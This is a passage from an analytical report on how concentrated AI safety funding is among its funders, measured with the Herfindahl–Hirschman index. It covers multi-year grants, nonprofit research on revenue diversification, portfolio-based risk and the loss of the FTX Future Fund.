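p² ≤ Σ w_t s_t²

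Summing over all funders gives the pooled HHI on the left and the weighted average of the yearly HHIs on the right. The two are equal only if each funder's share is the same in every year that contains any money. Otherwise, the difference measures how much the funders' shares vary from year to year.

For the example counted at award, the weighted average is

(150 × 0.52 + 60 × 1 + 60 × 1) / 270 = 0.733

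which is well above the pooled 0.556. Counted by payments, the weighted average is 0.563, so most of the difference comes from booking B's award in a single year.

Weighting each year's HHI by that year's total giving is essential. Suppose one donor gives $1 billion in year one, and ten other donors give $1 million each in year two. The yearly HHIs are 1 and 0.1. Their simple average is 0.55, but their weighted average is 0.99. The pooled HHI is 0.98 because nearly all the money came from one donor.

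For the funder table, pooling 2025 and 2026 gives an HHI of 0.369, slightly below the weighted average of the two years' HHIs, 0.379. The difference is small because Coefficient Giving dominates in both years. The pooled HHI is still above the 0.330 for 2026 alone, which is possible because the inequality only guarantees that it is no higher than the weighted average. Expected 2026 funding makes up 77% of the pooled total, so pooling does little to reduce the dependence on forecasts.

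### What a long window hides

Pooling years lowers the HHI most when donors take turns. If C gives $50 million in every odd year and D gives $50 million in every even year, the HHI is 1 in each year but 0.5 over any two consecutive years. If ten donors take turns giving equal amounts, one per year, the yearly HHI is still 1 and the ten-year HHI is 0.1.

Which figure is more useful depends on whether grantees can carry money from one year to the next. A grantee with large reserves, or with two-year grants from both donors, has two sources of support, but one that spends each grant within the year depends on a single donor each year and cannot turn to the other if that donor refuses.

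A long window can also include donors who have left. Suppose B does not renew after year three, while A continues to give $60 million a year. Over five years, A gives $300 million and B gives $90 million, so the HHI is 0.645 and the effective number of funders is 1.55. But A supplies all the money in years four and five. Someone who joined the field in year four and relied on the five-year figure might waste time preparing an application to B.

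Manifund's Trace database contains cases of this. Its dated grants go back to 2007, and Manifund lists the archived website of the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in 2022, among its sources. A user who pools all the years therefore counts that fund's money. Another case is the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It began in 2023 with more than $10 million, distributed most of the money in 2024 and 2025, and had announced no new grantees in 2026 by November. Manifund thinks it is winding down.

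Straight-line spreading also delays the point at which the HHI shows that a funder has left. In the example, the spread HHI stays at 0.556 through year three and reaches 1.000 only in year four, when B's grantees have already run out of B's money. Counting grants at award gives 1.000 in year two, which is early warning for the grantees but a false alarm if B planned to renew. Publishing the yearly award figures next to one pooled figure, and naming any funder that has stopped making grants, reduces both problems.

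### BlueDot, Redwood and Epoch AI

Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million grant to BlueDot in 2025 covers three years, or about $8.5 million a year. If the grant is part of the $409 million in the funder table, spreading it over 2025 to 2027 removes $17.1 million from the 2025 figure. This lowers Coefficient Giving's share from 72.2% to 71.4% and the HHI from 0.541 to 0.530.

That calculation is incomplete because it moves money out of 2025 without adding the 2025 part of earlier multi-year grants. If a funder awards the same amount each year, for terms of the same length, spreading its grants over those terms doesn't change its yearly totals. The calculation makes a difference for Coefficient Giving mainly because its awards are growing fast.

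Two of the large 2026 awards have a published term. Coefficient Giving said that its staff had recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on keeping AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If each grant starts in the year of its award, the yearly amounts are as follows:

| Grant ($m) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
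|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | – |
| Redwood Research | – | 35.0 | 35.0 | – |
| Epoch AI | – | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| **All three, spread** | **8.5** | **66.2** | **66.2** | **22.7** |
| **All three, at award** | **25.6** | **138.0** | **0** | **0** |

Spreading these grants lowers Coefficient Giving's expected share for 2026 from 54.0% to 52.1%, and the HHI from 0.330 to 0.313. Using calendar years is rough, however, because Coefficient Giving announced the Redwood money in September, for "the next two years". If that money were spread by month from the start of September, only about $11.7 million would fall in 2026, with $35 million in 2027 and $23.3 million in 2028.

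Most of Coefficient Giving's other 2026 grants have no published term in these sources, but a hypothetical case shows how much the terms could matter. Suppose all its awards lasted two years, with half the money counted in the year of the award and half in the next. Its reported $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and $1 billion for 2026 would then give $259.5 million for 2025 and $675.5 million for 2026. If the other funders' figures stayed the same, its share would be 62.3% in 2025 and 44.2% in 2026, compared with 69.1% and 54.0% when each grant is counted in full in the year it was awarded.

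Those lower shares are biased, though, because the calculation spreads one funder's grants over several years and counts everyone else's in full. Other funders are also growing quickly and may make multi-year awards too. An analyst who does not know the terms of the other funders' grants would do better to count every grant in full in the year it was awarded than to spread only the best-documented funder's grants.

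### GTR's "three to seven years"

Jan Beckers's €50 million commitment of September 2026 comes to €16.7 million a year if it lasts three years and €7.1 million a year if it lasts seven. The table below shows how the choice of period changes the 2026 figures, assuming $1.20 to the euro.

| Treatment of the €50m | GTR's 2026 amount ($m) | Coefficient Giving's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full at award | 60.0 | 52.6% | 0.314 |
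| Over three years | 20.0 | 53.7% | 0.326 |
| Over seven years | 8.6 | 54.0% | 0.330 |

The length of the term hardly affects the field's HHI, but it more than doubles or halves GTR's figure. Counting the full amount at award would make GTR the seventh-largest funder in 2026 instead of the eleventh. It would also mix two kinds of commitment, because Beckers promised the money to a fund that still has to choose most of its grantees, while Coefficient Giving has already chosen Redwood and Epoch AI as recipients.

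The choice of period matters more for NVIDIA's five-year commitment of computing power, if that counts as AI safety funding. Counting the full $250 million in 2026 ties NVIDIA with the OpenAI Foundation as the second-largest funder and lowers that year's HHI to 0.270. If the commitment is spread out at $50 million a year, NVIDIA is the seventh-largest funder and the HHI is 0.313.

### The OpenAI Foundation's promises and payments

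The OpenAI Foundation's giving has at least three stages. By late September 2026, it had announced $815 million, approved grant agreements for over $750 million and paid nearly $200 million, according to Inside Philanthropy figures quoted by Manifund. The foundation counts approved agreements toward its goal of granting $1 billion within a year, so it can reach that goal long before grantees have received the money. In early December, 格隆汇's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and paid several hundred million dollars.

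These totals don't belong in a table of AI safety funders, because they cover all the foundation's programmes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets in the life sciences alone. The closest figure for AI safety is the $130 million or more in AI resilience grants.

If the OpenAI Foundation had paid out the same fraction of this $130 million as of the $815 million, grantees would have received about $32 million. Replacing $130 million with $32 million, and leaving the other rows unchanged, raises the 2026 HHI from 0.362 to 0.401. But the higher figure mixes one funder's payments with other funders' awards. If every funder had paid the same fraction of its commitments, the shares would not change and the HHI would still be 0.362. Payments and commitments give different indices only when some funders have paid a larger fraction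 than others, and nobody has published enough payment data to say whether that is true in AI safety.

### Renewals, cancellations and missing terms

Renewals can create a cycle in the award figures. If B renews its $90 million every three years, the HHI at award goes 0.520, 1.000, 1.000 and then repeats, even though neither donor changes its behaviour. Epoch AI's $68 million is also a renewal, and is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years. Spread over three years, the grant is $22.7 million a year, up from an average of less than $8.5 million. Comparing the full $68 million with an average earlier year would make the new annual funding look three times as large as it is.

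A renewal may also replace part of an older grant. In August 2024 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave BlueDot a two-year grant, which it first reported as about $4.98 million. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* records that the amount was changed to $2.47 million in February 2025. This is almost exactly half the original, which would make sense if the larger 2025 grant replaced the second year. An analyst who spread the original $4.98 million over two years and then added the 2025 grant would probably count some of BlueDot's support twice.

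When a funder cancels part of a grant, the analyst should subtract the cancelled amount from the year the grant was awarded. Suppose B withdraws its final $30 million before year three. Reducing B's award to $60 million makes the two donors equal in year one, with an HHI of 0.500. Entering the cancellation as −$30 million in year three would instead leave a total of $30 million for that year, with A's share at 2, B's at −1 and an impossible HHI of 5. Correcting the award year changes figures for past years, which is another reason to date published figures. SFF, for example, reduced the recommended total for its 2026 main round from $64.58 million to $63.13 million within about two weeks of announcing it.

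Spreading the grant also leaves B's paid instalments in years one and two. In year three A is the only donor, so the HHI rises from 0.556 to 1.000. Cancelling an instalment therefore makes year one look less concentrated if the analyst counts grants at award, and year three more concentrated if the analyst spreads them.

Some pledges have no stated term. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reported that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience without saying how quickly it would give the money away. Counting all of it as AI safety funding in 2025 would give the foundation 97.8% of the field's money and raise the HHI to 0.956, although the foundation had awarded only $40.5 million. Without a term, the pledge can't be divided into annual amounts, so it is better to leave it out and count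 the grants as the foundation makes them.

For an ordinary grant with a known recipient but no published term, the analyst can calculate the index twice, once with the shortest plausible term and once with the longest. A one-year term gives the same result as counting the full grant in the year it is awarded, if the work starts that year. Funders could remove this guesswork by publishing the term of every grant, as the Packard Foundation does in *Candid*, which lists terms in months.

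## How research on nonprofits measures and tests revenue concentration

Researchers who study nonprofits have used the HHI since 1991, but mostly to describe the income of one organisation, not the funders of a whole field. Each share is the fraction of that income that comes from one *revenue stream*, a type of income such as donations, government grants or fees. These researchers have also tested whether concentration goes with worse results, which nobody seems to have done for AI safety.

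### Tuckman and Chang's four ratios

Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang brought the index into nonprofit research as part of a method for spotting financially vulnerable charities. A charity was vulnerable, in their definition, if a financial shock such as the loss of a major source of funds would probably make it cut its services immediately. Keating, Fischer and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing Financial Vulnerability in the Nonprofit Sector*, describe the method. It uses four warning signs that anyone can calculate from a tax return: few revenue sources, low net assets, low administrative costs and low income from operations. (Low administrative costs are a warning sign because a charity with little overhead has little to cut before it reaches its services.)

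Tuckman and Chang measured the first sign with the HHI of a charity's revenue streams. They calculated the four ratios for 4,730 American nonprofits from 1983 tax returns and split the nonprofits into fifths on each ratio. A nonprofit in the worst fifth on one ratio was "at risk", and one in the worst fifth on all four was "severely at risk". This standard is relative, so at least a fifth of the sample would have been classed as at risk however healthy the sector was.

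Tuckman and Chang did not check whether the ratios predicted trouble. Greenlee and Trussel first did so in 2000, using the returns of 6,795 nonprofits for 1992 to 1995. They counted a nonprofit as vulnerable if its spending on programmes fell over three years, and three of the four ratios were related to such falls. Hager found in 2001 that the ratios could predict the closure of some arts organisations but not others. Keating and colleagues then compared the ratios with two models that analysts use to forecast corporate bankruptcy. One of the corporate models explained distress among nonprofits better than the ratios did, but neither the ratios nor the corporate models predicted well which nonprofits would get into difficulty.

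### The rescaled index

Many later studies turn the index round, so that a high score means diversified income, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

diversification = (1 − HHI) / ((n − 1)/n)

Here n is the number of revenue streams in the researcher's classification, including any that bring in no money. The maximum value of 1 − HHI is (n − 1)/n, which occurs when all n streams are equal, so dividing by it makes the highest possible score 1. An organisation with only one stream scores 0.

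Rescaling gives scores from long and short classifications the same range, but it makes the score depend on the number of streams listed. An organisation that gets half its money from donations and half from fees has an HHI of 0.5 however many other streams the researcher lists. Its rescaled score is 0.75 if the classification has three streams and 0.54 if it has 13, because 11 of the 13 are empty.

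The formula HHI = (1 + CV²)/n, where CV is the coefficient of variation, shows what the rescaled version measures. Substituting it into the definition gives

diversification = 1 − CV²/(n − 1)

CV² cannot exceed n − 1, so the last term is the inequality among the streams as a fraction of the maximum possible. For the AI safety funder table, the rescaled index is 0.52 in 2025, with eight funders, and 0.73 for expected giving in 2026, with thirteen. Counting the five funders missing from 2025 as having given nothing lowers that year's index to 0.50, although nobody's giving has changed. The plain HHI is the better choice for a field of donors, which has no fixed list to determine n, unlike a tax form with its set revenue lines.

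### One donor or a thousand

An HHI calculated from revenue streams doesn't show how many people or institutions fund a charity. A charity funded entirely by one billionaire's gifts has a single revenue stream, donations, and so does a charity funded by equal gifts from a thousand people. Both have an HHI of 1 by revenue stream, but by donor the HHI is 1 for the first charity and 0.001 for the second.

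AI safety groups would be easy to misjudge in this way. Resolution has one funder, while FAR.AI announced more than $30 million from several funders. If philanthropic grants were their only income, both groups would get the worst possible score for diversification.

The index can also make a nonprofit's revenue look more diversified than it is. Suppose a research group receives a $9 million grant and earns $1 million in interest on the money before spending it. Its HHI by revenue stream is 0.82 rather than 1, because interest counts as a separate type of income. But the interest would also stop if the funder did not renew the grant.

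### What happens when researchers merge streams

Researchers do not agree on how many revenue streams to use. Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016), in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*, found classifications with between three and nineteen streams. This is mostly because of the data available. Unless someone has digitised the full tax forms, the usual American datasets combine gifts from individuals, foundation grants and government grants as "contributions", so many researchers use three streams: contributions, earned income and investment income.

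Chikoto and colleagues use two invented organisations to show what this loses. Each has an income of $100. Organisation A gets $1, $49 and $50 from three streams, and organisation B gets $25, $25 and $50. If a researcher merges the first two streams, the organisations look identical:

| Measure | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| HHI, three separate streams | 0.490 | 0.375 |
| HHI, first two streams merged | 0.500 | 0.500 |
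| Rescaled index, three separate streams | 0.765 | 0.938 |
| Rescaled index, first two streams merged | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows apply the rescaled formula to the same example. Merging streams, like merging funders, can never lower the plain HHI, but it can lower the rescaled index because it reduces n. Here, merging makes both organisations look perfectly diversified, even though A gets 99% of its money from two streams.

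### Four versions tested on 103,701 nonprofits

To test whether this matters in practice, Chikoto and colleagues calculated the rescaled index in four ways for 103,701 American nonprofits. The first version used the three usual streams, and the second separated government grants from other contributions. The third used the seven most common streams in the sample, and the fourth used all 13 on the tax form.

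Only 4.9% of the nonprofits had a single income stream, about 44% had five or more, and two had all 13. But 44% of the sample had more than one stream in only one of the three broad categories. For example, a nonprofit might receive both public gifts and government grants but have at most one kind each of earned and investment income. The three-stream index does not measure this variety within a category.

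The researchers then tested whether each version predicted two outcomes. The first was volatility. They estimated each organisation's expected revenue in 2003 from its usual level and the general trend between 1998 and 2003, then measured how far its actual revenue was from that estimate. The average deviation was 2.1%, calculated on logarithms of revenue. For an organisation with an expected revenue of $1 million, that means actual revenue about a quarter lower or a third higher.

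The other outcome was growth in total revenue from 1998 to 2003. Both sets of regressions controlled for factors such as age, overheads, location and type of work. Chikoto and colleagues also ran them on three smaller groups of nonprofits: those with several revenue streams only within donations, only within earned income or only within investment income.

These are the coefficients on the diversification index, with "ns" marking those that are not statistically significant at the 5% level:

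| Outcome and group | 3 streams | 4 streams | 7 streams | 13 streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Volatility** | | | | |
| All 103,701 | −0.009 ns | 0.006 ns | 0.026 ns | 0.015 ns |
| Donations (25,175) | 0.063 | −0.023 ns | −0.006 ns | −0.050 ns |
| Earned income (16,298) | 0.061 | 0.217 | 0.146 | 0.179 |
| Investment income (3,603) | 0.064 ns | 0.057 ns | 0.230 | 0.258 |
| **Five-year growth** | | | | |
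| All 103,701 | 0.004 ns | −0.006 ns | −0.077 | −0.078 |
| Donations (25,175) | −0.066 | −0.096 | −0.149 | −0.159 |
| Earned income (16,298) | −0.104 | −0.167 | −0.168 | −0.201 |
| Investment income (3,603) | 0.030 ns | −0.050 ns | −0.399 | −0.450 |

In the full sample, no version of the index predicted volatility. Versions with three or four revenue streams did not predict growth either, but in versions with seven or 13, greater diversification was associated with slower growth.

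The growth effect is small for most organisations. The coefficient of −0.078 means that growth over five years differs by 7.8 percentage points between a nonprofit with a single revenue stream and one with 13 equal streams. A more typical difference in the index, one standard deviation, corresponds to about two percentage points of growth, while the median nonprofit grew by 25% over the period. The model, including its controls, explains only about 3% of the variation in growth.

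In the smaller groups, the more detailed versions linked diversification within earned income or within investment income to more volatility. Volatility is also in logarithms here, so the coefficient of 0.179 for earned income means that deviations from expected revenue are about 20% larger at the diversified extreme than at the concentrated one. For investment income, the coefficient of 0.258 means they are about 29% larger. The investment result may arise because income from several kinds of volatile investment varies more than income from a savings account.

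Chikoto and colleagues also report that the effect for the investment group changes direction between the three-stream and 13-stream versions. The coefficient behind that claim is −0.064 in their summary but 0.064 in their detailed results. It is not significant with either sign, so the discrepancy matters little. (The growth coefficient of −0.078 also appears once as −0.074.) With 32 coefficients in the table, one or two would probably pass the 5% test by chance. The donations effect of 0.063, which disappears in the other three versions, could plausibly be one of these chance results.

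For anyone worried about losing a funder, a more serious weakness is that the study could measure five-year growth only for organisations with records for both 1998 and 2003. A nonprofit that lost its only funder in 2000 and closed would not be in the sample. If concentration makes some organisations grow faster and causes others to close, this method will detect the growth but miss most of the closures.

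### Stability against growth

The finding on volatility contradicts a better-known result from Carroll and Stater's *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (2009), which found that nonprofits could make their revenue less volatile by relying more equally on earned income, investments and contributions. The paper used data on almost 300,000 nonprofits from 1991 to 2003. It also found that revenue was more volatile at nonprofits that relied mainly on contributions and less volatile at larger ones. Stater told Stanford Social Innovation Review (*Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*) that size mattered more than diversification.

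The disagreement is more likely to come from the samples than from merging streams. Carroll and Stater followed organisations over 13 years, while Chikoto and colleagues measured volatility only in 2003, an unusual year for investments and donations after the stock market's fall. Merging streams cannot explain the disagreement because Chikoto and colleagues included a version with the same three streams and copied Carroll and Stater's measure of volatility. Carroll and Stater's result deserves more weight on stability, though it describes broad types of income and not the number of donors.

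Other researchers care more about growth. In "How Nonprofits Get Really Big" (2007), William Foster and Gail Fine argued that the largest nonprofits had mostly grown by concentrating on one kind of funding. Foster, a partner at the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan, told the Stanford magazine that 90% of the organisations that reach $50 million in revenue get 90% of their money from a single source. Foster used "source" to mean a category, such as government funding, which may include many separate payers.

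Chikoto and Neely (2014), in *Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity*, tested this idea on American tax data from 1998 to 2003 and found that nonprofits with concentrated revenue did grow faster. They also noticed that the estimated effect changed as they added revenue streams to the index, and this led to the 2016 study. Because the two studies share two researchers and a data source, they support each other less than two independent studies would.

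Foster and Fine studied only successful organisations, so their evidence cannot show that concentration caused the success. Unsuccessful organisations may be just as concentrated, and a more recent Bridgespan study suggests that they are. In *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding*, Kelley, Senbet and colleagues (2025) examined a random sample of 175 nonprofits working on civil rights, the environment or youth services. They divided income into five categories: government, fees and other earned income, foundations, individuals, and companies.

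One category supplied at least half of the revenue for 74% of the nonprofits in the sample. Another 11% had no such dominant category, and the remaining 15% did not publish enough data to tell. About 87% of the nonprofits with adequate data therefore had a dominant category. Kelley and colleagues found no correlation between an organisation's size and whether it relied on one category.

They take this as support for focusing on one kind of funding. But if small nonprofits rely on one category nearly as often as very large ones, this reliance does not explain why some became very large. However, the main category supplied a smaller share of revenue on average in the new sample (about three-quarters) than in Bridgespan's earlier study of nonprofits with revenue above $50 million (90%). That could mean that concentration helps nonprofits grow, or that only a few kinds of payer, such as governments,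 can support an organisation of that size.

Candid's *Diversifying revenue sources where nonprofits find funding* reports that very few nonprofits rely exclusively on a single revenue source. This is compatible with relying mainly on one category, as a nonprofit does if it gets 90% of its income from the government and 10% from individuals.

Foster agrees with Carroll and Stater that a nonprofit should not depend entirely on one source, and told the Stanford magazine that their study showed the first 5% or 10% of diversification to matter most. This is sensible advice, but the index has a similar pattern built in. If a nonprofit has two streams and the smaller one supplies a share p of income, then 1 − HHI is 2p(1 − p). Raising p from 0 to 10% increases this by 0.18, while raising it from 40% to 50% increases it by only 0.02. If a regression treats the effect of the index as a straight line,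 as those in the 2016 study do, any effect it finds will be nine times as large for the first increase as for the second, whatever the data look like.

### Why the results differ

Two nonprofits can diversify their revenue equally, as measured by the index, and get different results, because the kind of income also matters. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* (Mayer, Wang and colleagues, 2014) found that replacing some earned or investment income with donations lowered volatility. Expected revenue fell when donations replaced earned income but rose when they replaced investment income.

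A nonprofit with 60% of its income from fees, 20% from donations and 20% from investments has an HHI of 0.44. If it moves 20 percentage points from fees to donations, its HHI falls to 0.36. The HHI of a nonprofit with 60% from investments and 20% from each of the other two sources falls by the same amount if it moves 20 points from investments to donations. Based on Mayer and colleagues' results, the first nonprofit should expect less income after the change and the second more. Any index calculated only from the sizes of the shares would change by the same amount in both cases.

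Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. *Does Revenue Concentration Really Bring Organizational Efficiency?* (2023), a study of the housing charity Habitat for Humanity, looked at efficiency instead of stability or growth. It reports a U-shaped relationship, in which nonprofits were most efficient when their revenue was either fully concentrated or fully diverse. A straight-line regression could miss this relationship by averaging the two arms of the U. Habitat's branches do similar work, which makes the comparison fairer, but studying one charity doesn't show whether the pattern holds for a research institute.

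Results also vary by sector and period. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* covers 11,335 American nonprofits from 2003 to 2020 and reports that diversification harmed their financial health. In a dissertation using data from 2004 to 2012, Choi found that diversification reduced volatility in normal times but helped less in a recession.

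In a 2019 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager combined 296 estimates from 40 studies and found a small positive association between revenue diversification and financial health. The size of the association varied with how finely the original researchers had measured revenue. The estimates are far from independent, since each study contributed more than seven on average. They also cover many different outcomes, so a particular nonprofit cannot tell from the small positive average whether to expect steadier income, faster growth or a better chance of survival.

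In a plain-language account for Nonprofit Quarterly, Hung and Hager judge the arguments for and against diversification to be about even. More revenue streams can give an organisation other money to turn to and more freedom from any one payer's demands. But each stream needs its own skills and staff time, and one stream can reduce another. In their example, a museum visitor buys a book in the gift shop and then feels no need to donate, so the museum makes $15 on the book and loses a $150 gift.

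Chang, Tuckman and Chikoto-Schultz (2018), in *Income diversity and nonprofit financial health*, reviewed a selection of the literature and came to a similar view. They found mixed results overall, but diversification tended to go with stability and concentration with growth. That is probably the fairest summary of the dispute. The two findings are compatible, because an organisation that puts all its effort into its best source of money may well grow faster until that source fails.

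### From categories to named donors

A better measure of dependence would use the amount each donor gives to each charity. American charities report these amounts to the tax authorities on a confidential form called Schedule B. They must list any donor whose separate gifts of $1,000 or more add up to at least $5,000 in the year, whether the donor is a person, company, foundation or government. Duquette, Kanter and Karol (2026), in *“B” is for “Big Gifts”*, analysed these records for 2010 to 2023.

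The records contain names and addresses but no tax numbers, so the researchers trained a program to infer each donor's type from its name. It correctly classified about 95% of the donors whose type they already knew. For 2023 they found $474 billion in large gifts to about 210,000 charities. Governments gave $208 billion, foundations and donor-advised funds $152 billion, companies $67 billion and individuals $35 billion, and $12 billion came from donors they could not classify. The figure for individuals is low partly because many rich people give through a foundation or a donor-advised fund.

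Duquette and colleagues do not calculate an HHI or any other index of concentration by donor, and their totals by type of funder cannot be used to calculate one. Squaring the five shares and adding them gives an HHI of 0.32, almost the same as the 0.33 expected for AI safety funding in 2026, but the two figures are not comparable. The first treats all government agencies in the country as one funder and all foundations as another, while more than half of the AI safety money is expected to come through a single organisation.

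Their figures on gift size come closer to measuring concentration. Gifts of $1 million or more made up at least 70% of the money from each type of donor. Among companies, foundations and individuals, only about 2% of the entries were that large. But each entry is one donor's total for one charity, so a foundation that gives $1 million to each of 100 charities appears as 100 entries. The figures therefore show that a small share of gifts supplies most of the money, but not how many donors made those gifts.

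Someone with access to the records could fairly easily calculate a donor HHI for each charity from its total income and the amount it lists for each large donor. Donors below the $5,000 limit would add almost nothing to the sum of squares. An HHI for a whole field is harder to calculate, because the analyst would have to recognise the same donor under different spellings in hundreds of filings, and a gift through a donor-advised fund may appear under the name of the charity that manages the fund.

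For AI safety, these records would be useful but incomplete. Public universities do not file the form, and neither do most research groups outside the United States. Outsiders can see the donor lists only of private foundations, which must publish them. The public can therefore use the form to learn who funds a foundation, but not which donors support an ordinary research charity.

The nearest precedent for an index over named donors comes from research on foreign aid. In 2007 the economists Stephen Knack and Aminur Rahman measured how fragmented aid was in each recipient country by subtracting the sum of the donors' squared shares from 1. The same calculation for AI safety gives 0.46 for 2025 and 0.67 for expected 2026. Knack and Rahman were worried about high values. They argued that many small donors, each concerned with its own projects, would hire skilled officials away from the government,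 and they found that the quality of the civil service tended to decline where aid was more fragmented. A government is a very different recipient from a research charity, but a lower HHI has drawbacks for charities too, since a small AI safety group with ten funders may have to write ten applications and ten sets of reports.

### What applies to a research field

The warning about categories applies to AI safety, where an index that divides the field's money into philanthropy, government and industry would not show how much of the philanthropy comes from one couple. The funder table avoids that mistake, but some of its rows, such as Longview's, still combine multiple donors. Anyone who publishes an HHI should say what each share represents and, if the data allow, recalculate the index with the largest row split up.

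These estimates do not apply to a whole field, because the studies compare organisations with different mixes of income, whereas a field's HHI describes the donors to many organisations at once. For example, the rescaled index for AI safety rises by about 0.20 between 2025 and expected 2026. The growth coefficient of −0.078 would then imply about 1.6 percentage points less growth over five years, yet total funding is expected to more than triple in one year. The main reasons for that increase are decisions by a few wealthy donors, and no regression on charities in 1998 contains anything comparable.

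A field's HHI does not determine how concentrated each organisation's funding is. Suppose two donors each give $50 million to a field with two organisations, so the field's HHI is 0.5. If the donors support different organisations, each organisation has one donor and an HHI of 1. If each donor splits its money equally between the two organisations, each organisation has an HHI of 0.5.

There is one firm connection between the two levels, and it follows from the inequality for pooled years, with organisations in place of years. Write w_o for the fraction of the field's money that goes to organisation o, and HHI_o for that organisation's own HHI, calculated from its philanthropic donors. A funder's share of the field is then the weighted average of its shares in the organisations, so

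field HHI ≤ Σ w_o HHI_o

The two sides are equal only if every organisation has the same mix of donors. The figures in the funder table therefore imply that the average donor HHI of AI safety organisations in 2025, weighted by the money each received, was at least 0.541. The true average is probably well above that, because funders choose different grantees. An organisation that also earns fees or has government contracts depends less on its donors than this suggests. The average also gives most weight to the organisations that received the most grant money, so a small organisation's donor HHI could be much higher or lower.

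## What the indices say about the risk of losing funding

Studies of nonprofits give mixed evidence on whether diversified income is steadier. Portfolio theory, which investors use to calculate the risk of holding several assets together, helps explain why. How much a field's funding varies depends on its HHI, but also on how erratic each donor's giving is and whether donors cut back at the same time.

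### From the HHI to variability

Suppose donor i is expected to give x_i in a year, and the standard deviation of that amount is σ times x_i. Here σ measures how much a donor's giving varies over time, relative to its size, and for now it is the same for every donor. (In the earlier formula for the HHI, σ was the spread between donors in a single year.) Any two donors have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if their giving is unrelated and 1 if it always rises and falls together. The variance of the field's total is then each donor's own variance plus a term for every pair:

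variance = σ² Σ x_i² + ρσ² Σ x_i x_j (the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j)

Dividing by the square of the expected total turns the amounts into shares. The first sum becomes the HHI. Since the shares add up to 1, so does the square of their sum, which leaves 1 − HHI for the pairs. Taking the square root gives

relative variability of the total = σ × √(HHI + ρ(1 − HHI))

These are the results for the funder table:

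| Correlation ρ | 2025 (HHI 0.541) | Expected 2026 (HHI 0.330) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74σ | 0.57σ | 22% |
| 0.2 | 0.80σ | 0.68σ | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.88σ | 0.82σ | 7% |
| 0.8 | 0.95σ | 0.93σ | 2% |
| 1 | σ | σ | 0% |

If donors are independent, the fall in the HHI makes funding noticeably steadier. A correlation of 0.5 between donors removes about two thirds of that gain. At that correlation, no number of small donors could bring the variability below 0.71σ.

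Total funding varies less when donors' giving tends to move in opposite directions. Two equal donors with a correlation of −0.5 give a variability of 0.5σ, compared with 0.71σ if they are independent. *Nonprofit Revenue Strategy and Downside Risk* (2023) tested a version of this idea on nonprofits' financial data for 2008 to 2012. Its results suggest that choosing revenue sources with negative correlations can reduce volatility and the risk of extreme losses, which simply equalising revenue streams does not account for.

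The standard deviation can fall while an extreme loss stays just as likely, so extreme losses need to be measured separately. Suppose each AI safety funder has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. Coefficient Giving provides more than half the money in both columns of the funder table, so the field loses more than half its money if and only if Coefficient Giving leaves. The chance of that is 10% in both 2025 and 2026, even though the HHI is much lower in 2026. With ten equal and independent donors, it would be about 1 in 7,000.

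### When the largest donor is the steadiest

Real donors are not equally erratic. If they are independent but each has its own variability σ_i, the formula becomes

relative variability of the total = √(Σ s_i² σ_i²)

In one hypothetical field, one donor gives 70% of the money and three others give 10% each. The large donor's giving varies by 10% and each small donor's by 50%. If these variations are independent, total funding varies by 11%. In a second field, four donors give 25% each and each donor's giving varies independently by 50%, so the total varies by 25%. The first field has an HHI of 0.52 and the second 0.25, yet funding in the first varies less than half as much. The first field's funding remains steadier as long as the large donor's giving varies by less than about 34%.

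Someone defending Coefficient Giving's dominance could use this argument, but they would need evidence that it is a steady donor. A few years of steady giving are weak evidence, since the donor may still leave.

Qu (2016), in *Two Essays on Nonprofit Finance*, proposed portfolio theory as a better guide to nonprofit revenue than the HHI, which doesn't take into account what the sources are. Using American tax returns for 1998 to 2003, Qu estimated the expected return and risk of five revenue sources and the correlations between them. For several kinds of nonprofit, Qu then calculated the "efficient frontier", the mixes of revenue with the lowest risk for each level of expected return, from which a manager can choose.

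Qu is right about the theory, but the method needs far more data than AI safety has. For the thirteen funders in the 2026 column, an analyst would have to estimate how much each one's giving varies, plus 78 correlations between pairs of funders, and five of those funders have no giving recorded for 2025. An AI safety group also can't choose its mix of donors as an investor chooses shares, because the donors have to agree. The HHI is cruder, but an analyst can calculate it.

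Correlations can also rise in a downturn, when diversification is most needed. Choi's *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility* attributes the weaker effect of diversification in the 2008 recession to the fact that downturns tend to hit all revenue streams together. In the formula, this is a rise in ρ, which shrinks the advantage of a low HHI, as in the lower rows of the table above.

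The type of revenue mattered too. Government grants and fees for services steadied nonprofits' income, while investment income made it more volatile, particularly in the crisis. Arts and public-benefit groups benefited from diversification before the recession but not during it, and afterwards the diversified groups had more volatile revenue. Choi studied types of income, but a downturn could hit AI safety donors together for the same reason.

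### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety has already lost a large donor. The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. According to Fortune (2022), it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion, and had awarded $160 million by 1 September. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Stephen McAleese, in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, estimated from the fund's grant database that about $32 million had gone to AI safety between February and August.

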